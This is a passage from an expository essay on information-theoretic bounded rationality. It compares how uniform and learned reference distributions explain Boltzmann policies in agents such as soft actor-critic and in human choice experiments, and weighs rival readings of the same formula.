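where Q_max is the highest available reward. The probability of drawing and accepting an action is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/α), so the accepted actions follow the Boltzmann policy exactly.

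In the example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform reference and α = 0.5, the agent accepts the best action whenever it comes up, the second 37 percent of the time and the third 14 percent. A draw succeeds with probability 0.501, so the agent needs 2.0 draws on average. The information cost is 0.266 nats, and exp(0.266) is only 1.3. The exact relation is

ln(average number of draws) = KL(π‖ρ) + (Q_max − expected reward)/α

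The last term is never negative, so exp(KL) is a lower bound on the number of draws. The two are equal only if all the actions the agent accepts are equally good, as in the earlier search, where one option in a hundred was a target.

| α | Average number of draws | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.98 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The effort also depends on things the information cost leaves out. The agent has to know Q_max or guess a value above it. If it guesses 1.5 when the true maximum is 1, it still follows the same policy but needs 5.4 draws. For sequences, Ortega and colleagues give a sampler that draws a whole path before accepting or rejecting it, which spares the agent from computing the values of later states. This sampler needs about 1,000 paths on average for ten independent copies of the three-action decision. An agent that settles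 each decision before starting the next needs 20 draws, for the same information cost of 2.66 nats.

A uniform reference is a fair model of an agent that draws blindly from a list of options and tests each one, but soft actor-critic doesn't work this way. Its policy network computes a mean and a standard deviation in one pass and then adds noise, which takes the same number of operations whether the standard deviation is 0.01 or 0.5. The usual target entropy allows 2.44 bits per action dimension, but raising or lowering that limit would not change the computing time. An agent with a table of Q-values does more work to sample from a softmax policy than to pick the best action, because both require reading every value, but sampling also requires computing exponentials and drawing a random number. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how information constraints relate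 to the time or memory that a program needs.

### Memory and message length

An agent that always takes the same action doesn't need to remember anything about the state, yet a uniform reference gives it the highest possible information cost, 2.89 nats per step in an Atari game with 18 actions. With a uniform reference, the cost measures memory accurately only if the agent uses all its actions equally often.

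A uniform reference correctly measures one kind of resource. Suppose a remote operator controls a robot with eight commands, using a fixed-length code of 3 bits per command. The operator sends 3 bits per step even when repeating one command all day, and the information cost relative to a uniform reference is also 3 bits. If the operator switches to a code with short words for frequent commands, the average message gets shorter over a long run, and a learned reference becomes the right measure.

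The lower information cost of random choices makes sense here too. If any of four commands will do, the operator can send 1 bit that identifies the group and let the robot pick a command from it at random. One bit is also the information cost of a uniform choice among four of the eight commands. But the operator can send fewer bits only if the receiver makes the random choice. In soft actor-critic, the network makes the choice and then sends the motors a fixed-length number, so a random command uses as much of the channel as a precise one.

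### What people do when capacity is short

Experiments on people support an information cost, but mostly with a learned reference. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, asked 200 people to learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one condition, the same key was right for all three images, and two of the images each had a second key that was just as good. For those two images, always pressing the shared key has an information cost of 1.10 nats under a uniform reference, while choosing between the two good keys with equal probability has a cost of only 0.41, so an agent with that reference would use both equally. An agent with a learned reference would always press the shared key, which earns the full reward and carries no information about the image.

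People preferred the shared key for both images, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and showed no such preference in a control condition without a shared key. Compared with the control condition, their choices depended less on the image and they earned more. But the preference was far weaker than in the theory's exact optimum. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that most participants fell short of the best possible trade-off and that motor habits unrelated to capacity may contribute to repeated presses of the same key.

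In another task, two of the three images had the same best key. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from 2 seconds to 1, people pressed that key more often for the third image, where it was only second best. They did not press the second-best key more often for the first two images. An agent that had simply become more random would have made both mistakes more often.

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave 75 people six images and seven keys. Each image had one right key worth 1 point, and a wrong key lost 0.18. The seventh key was safe and always earned 0.2. An agent that knows nothing about the image earns 0.2 by pressing the safe key and 0.04 on average by pressing keys at random. When the time limit fell from 2 seconds to 0.5, people pressed the safe key more often, used fewer keys and relied less on the image. A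 learned reference predicts this, whereas a uniform reference would make a hurried agent press keys more randomly.

Thirteen of the 75 did behave more like the random agent. They used six or seven keys with little regard to the image and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. Liu and Gershman suspect that these participants had not learned the values well. They also treat the number of actions a person considers as a separate limit from policy complexity. The two limits interact, since someone who considers only three keys can convey at most 1.6 bits about the image. A single information cost doesn't distinguish them.

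In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (Schach, Gottwald and Braun, 2018), ten people moved a robotic handle toward one of four overlapping targets. The movement always took 300 milliseconds, and a limit on reaction time restricted how long they could plan. When people started after 154 milliseconds on average, their movements carried 1.42 bits about the target. When they started after 202 milliseconds on average, this rose to 1.56 bits and they hit the target more often. The information therefore increased by about 3 bits per additional second of planning, which is good evidence that it uses up a real resource.

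In other blocks, one target appeared much more often than the rest. The information fell to between 1.0 and 1.1 bits, and people hit the target about as often as before. The drop alone doesn't show that people had changed their default, because the same movements carry less information when the target is easier to predict. But people also moved more precisely toward frequent targets. A fixed reference doesn't explain this at a given α, whereas an adapted one lowers the information penalty on movements toward frequent targets.

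The human data are also evidence against a constant cost per nat. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) fitted several cost functions to data from four experiments that varied the pause between trials, the number of images and the size of the reward. A cost proportional to the square of policy complexity fitted best, which makes the second bit cost three times as much as the first. They did not plan this analysis in advance, but if the result holds, a single α describes people only over a narrow range of behavior.

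### Duplicate actions and units

Even where a uniform reference fits the resource, it depends on how the actions are listed. Pitis gives the example of a language model that chooses among eleven equally good answers, where ten are paraphrases of one another and one is different. A Boltzmann policy with a uniform reference gives the paraphrases 91 percent of the probability in total and the different answer 9 percent. The different answer would have to be better by α ln 10 = 2.3α to be as likely as all the paraphrases together. If the model always gives the different answer, its information cost is ln 11 = 2.40 nats. With only one paraphrase on the list, the information cost would be ln 2 = 0.69 nats, although the behavior and the amount of computation would be the same.

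Ortega and colleagues show that splitting an option into several versions leaves the search effort unchanged if the option's reference probability is divided among them. In the example, each paraphrase would get a reference probability of 1/20 and the different answer 1/2, which makes the two meanings equally likely at every temperature. Policy complexity has the same advantage, because choosing the wording at random, regardless of the state, adds no information about the state.

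Pitis describes another repair, the nested logit model from economics. The agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within it, with a separate temperature for each stage. If the temperature between groups is twice the temperature within them, the paraphrases get 76 percent of the probability. Their share approaches one half only as the temperature within groups becomes very small relative to the temperature between them. Both repairs require someone to decide which actions count as versions of the same one.

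With continuous actions, a uniform reference depends on the variable used to describe the action, just as it depends on the list of actions in the discrete case. Suppose a car has a wheelbase of 2.7 meters and can turn its front wheels between 5 and 35 degrees to the left. The turning radius is the wheelbase divided by the tangent of the angle, so it ranges from 3.9 to 31 meters. If the reference is uniform in the steering angle, 34 percent of its turns have a radius above 10 meters. If it is uniform in the radius, 77 percent do. An agent that makes only these gentle turns and otherwise follows its reference has an information cost of 1.09 nats in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Changing the reference from uniform in angle to uniform in radius has the same effect on the policy as an extra reward of 3.8α for the gentlest turn relative to the sharpest.

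The remedy is to state and justify a base measure, the distribution with zero information cost. In Todorov's control problems, for example, the reference is how the system behaves without control. A designer concerned with motor precision could use the spread of commands the motor produces when nobody tries to be precise.

A uniform reference is still a reasonable neutral default. If the actions are distinct and of the same kind, such as moves in four compass directions, there is no reason in advance to favor one over another. A uniform reference also has the lowest worst-case information cost. The information cost of always taking action a is −ln ρ(a), which is ln|A| for every action under a uniform reference. Any other reference gives some action a probability below 1/|A|, so the information cost of always taking that action is above ln|A|. Pitis adds that a designer can add or remove actions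 without changing the relative probabilities of the others. These are reasons for a designer who doesn't know which actions are good to choose a uniform reference, but they don't show that the agent is short of any resource.

### Other readings of the same formula

The statistical-inference reading, known as control as inference, treats the Boltzmann policy as a belief. The model adds an imaginary observation that the agent acted "optimally", which is more probable when the reward is higher. In the three-action example, the probabilities of this observation are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, scaled so that the largest is one. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior then gives the Boltzmann policy, (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The overall probability of the observation is 0.501. The sampling agent accepts a draw with the same probability, because its procedure is a standard way to sample from a Bayesian belief. Here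 α determines how strongly a reward counts as evidence, and no part of the model represents a limited resource.

When transitions are random, exact inference would also revise the agent's beliefs about how they turn out. After "observing" success, the delivery robot would conclude that the lift probably stopped at the good door. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and looking for the best policy under that restriction, which restores the ordinary average over next states. *Decision, Inference, and Information* extends the equivalence to active inference, the theory of behavior based on Friston's free energy principle, where choosing actions is also a trade-off between policy complexity and expected cost.

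Economists have a different explanation for the Boltzmann policy, called random utility. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, but the values fluctuate. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale α, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann policy. Pitis cites a 1977 proof by Yellott that, with at least three options and independent noise of the same form, only the Gumbel distribution keeps the relative probability of two options unaffected by the others.

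If the fluctuations average zero, the highest of the three values averages 1.204, which is the value in the entropy form. If the fluctuations are changes in the agent's preferences that an observer can't see, the agent benefits from following them and the bonus of 0.416 is a real gain. If they are errors of judgment, the agent collects only 0.788, and the bonus is an overestimate like the one that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

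Pitis derives the formula from conditions on how an agent ought to choose. The first is that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values. With three actions, multiplying the first-to-second ratio by the second-to-third ratio gives the first-to-third ratio, while the corresponding Q-value differences add. Only an exponential turns sums into products in this way, so the policy must be a Boltzmann policy.

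The second condition is that an action's probability depends only on the value the agent would lose if the action were removed. Since the value of a set of actions can't depend on the order in which they are added, Pitis shows that the loss from removing an action with probability p must be −α ln(1 − p). In the example, the agent loses 0.047 if the worst action is removed and 0.547 if the best one is. Adding the actions one at a time gives a total value of 1.204, which is the expected reward of 0.788 plus the entropy bonus of 0.416. Pitis calls this bonus an option premium, the extra value of choosing for oneself rather than leaving the choice to a lottery with the same odds.

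Pitis describes the second condition as a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. The paraphrases show how strong it is. When the model can choose between two different answers, the option premium is 0.69α. Adding nine more wordings of one answer raises it to 2.40α. It is hard to believe that freedom to choose the wording is worth more than freedom to choose the answer, so this reading depends on a sensible list of actions as much as the resource reading does.

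### Telling the readings apart

All of these readings predict the same choice frequencies, so observing how often an agent takes each action can't distinguish them. Other measurements could, such as whether the agent, if allowed, hands the decision to a lottery that picks each action with the probability the agent would have given it. The expected reward is 0.788 whether the agent or the lottery chooses.

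| Reading | Source of the randomness | Value of deciding for oneself | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cost | Limited resource | 0.654 | Prefers the lottery |
| Control as inference | Uncertainty about which action is optimal | 0.788 | No preference |
| Random utility, changing preferences | Preferences hidden from the observer | 1.204 | Prefers to decide |
| Random utility, errors | Mistaken values | 0.788, though the agent expects 1.204 | Prefers to decide, without gaining from it |
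| Option premium | None specified | 1.204 | Prefers to decide |

Human behavior might not give a single answer. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that people sometimes seek more complex policies, for instance in games without an explicit reward, apparently because they like having control.

Another test is to change the supposed resource directly. If α reflects the scarcity of a real resource, it should rise when people have less time, and people should take longer when their choices carry more information. In Lai and Gershman's experiments, response time and policy complexity had a correlation between 0.51 and 0.67 in every condition, while the rival models without an information cost predicted a negative correlation. An option premium explains neither effect. Random utility could explain the effect of a deadline, because hurried judgments may be noisier, but it doesn't explain why the extra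 errors fell disproportionately on one key.

Brain recordings could add evidence that doesn't depend on choices. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* applies the model to a task with 40 possible target locations. A first cue narrows down the locations and, after a delay, a second identifies the target, so a person has to hold several plans in limited memory during the delay. The paper looks for that limit in the parietal and frontal cortex. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* studies mice that turn a wheel to report where a pattern appeared. It finds weaker dopamine responses at higher policy complexity. This fits Lai and Gershman's learning model, which subtracts the information cost from the reward before comparing it with what the agent expected. An option premium would instead add to the signal when the choice is more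 random.

The test is simpler for an artificial agent, because an engineer can measure the time, memory and energy it uses at different values of α. If none of them changes, the information cost doesn't measure any of them. It may still represent something outside the computation, as with a robot that has to steady itself to hit a narrow target.

### Agents that never count their own costs

The agents in this theory never consider what their own deliberation costs, so a critic might object that they don't economize at all. Ortega and colleagues leave such reasoning out on purpose, because reasoning about costs has its own cost, which would start an endless regress.

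They model deliberation as a game of incomplete information, in which a player doesn't know the exact goal. The agent prepares a series of solutions, each the best for a slightly higher penalty on deliberation than the last. Nature has secretly chosen one of the penalties, and the agent learns which only when it reaches that solution and has to stop. It doesn't need to know its limit in advance, because it has a suitable answer ready whenever it is interrupted.

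The reply works only if interrupted deliberation produces such solutions. Suppose an agent draws two actions from a uniform reference and keeps the better one. In the three-action example, it takes the best action 56 percent of the time, the second 33 percent and the worst 11 percent. This is not a Boltzmann policy, which would have equal ratios between the probabilities of neighboring actions here because their rewards are equally spaced. But free energy is a good approximation for this kind of search, since the agent earns 0.722 on average and the best policy with the same information cost would earn about 0.727.

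Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy one can construct an objective that the policy maximizes. An agent behaving as if it had an information cost is therefore weak evidence that the cost is real, unless someone measures the cost separately.

This reply doesn't apply to soft actor-critic, which calculates the log-probability of its actions at every update and includes it in the objective. It therefore explicitly optimizes a trade-off between reward and information. A high α doesn't stop its computation earlier, and the trade-off doesn't make its optimization problem smaller.
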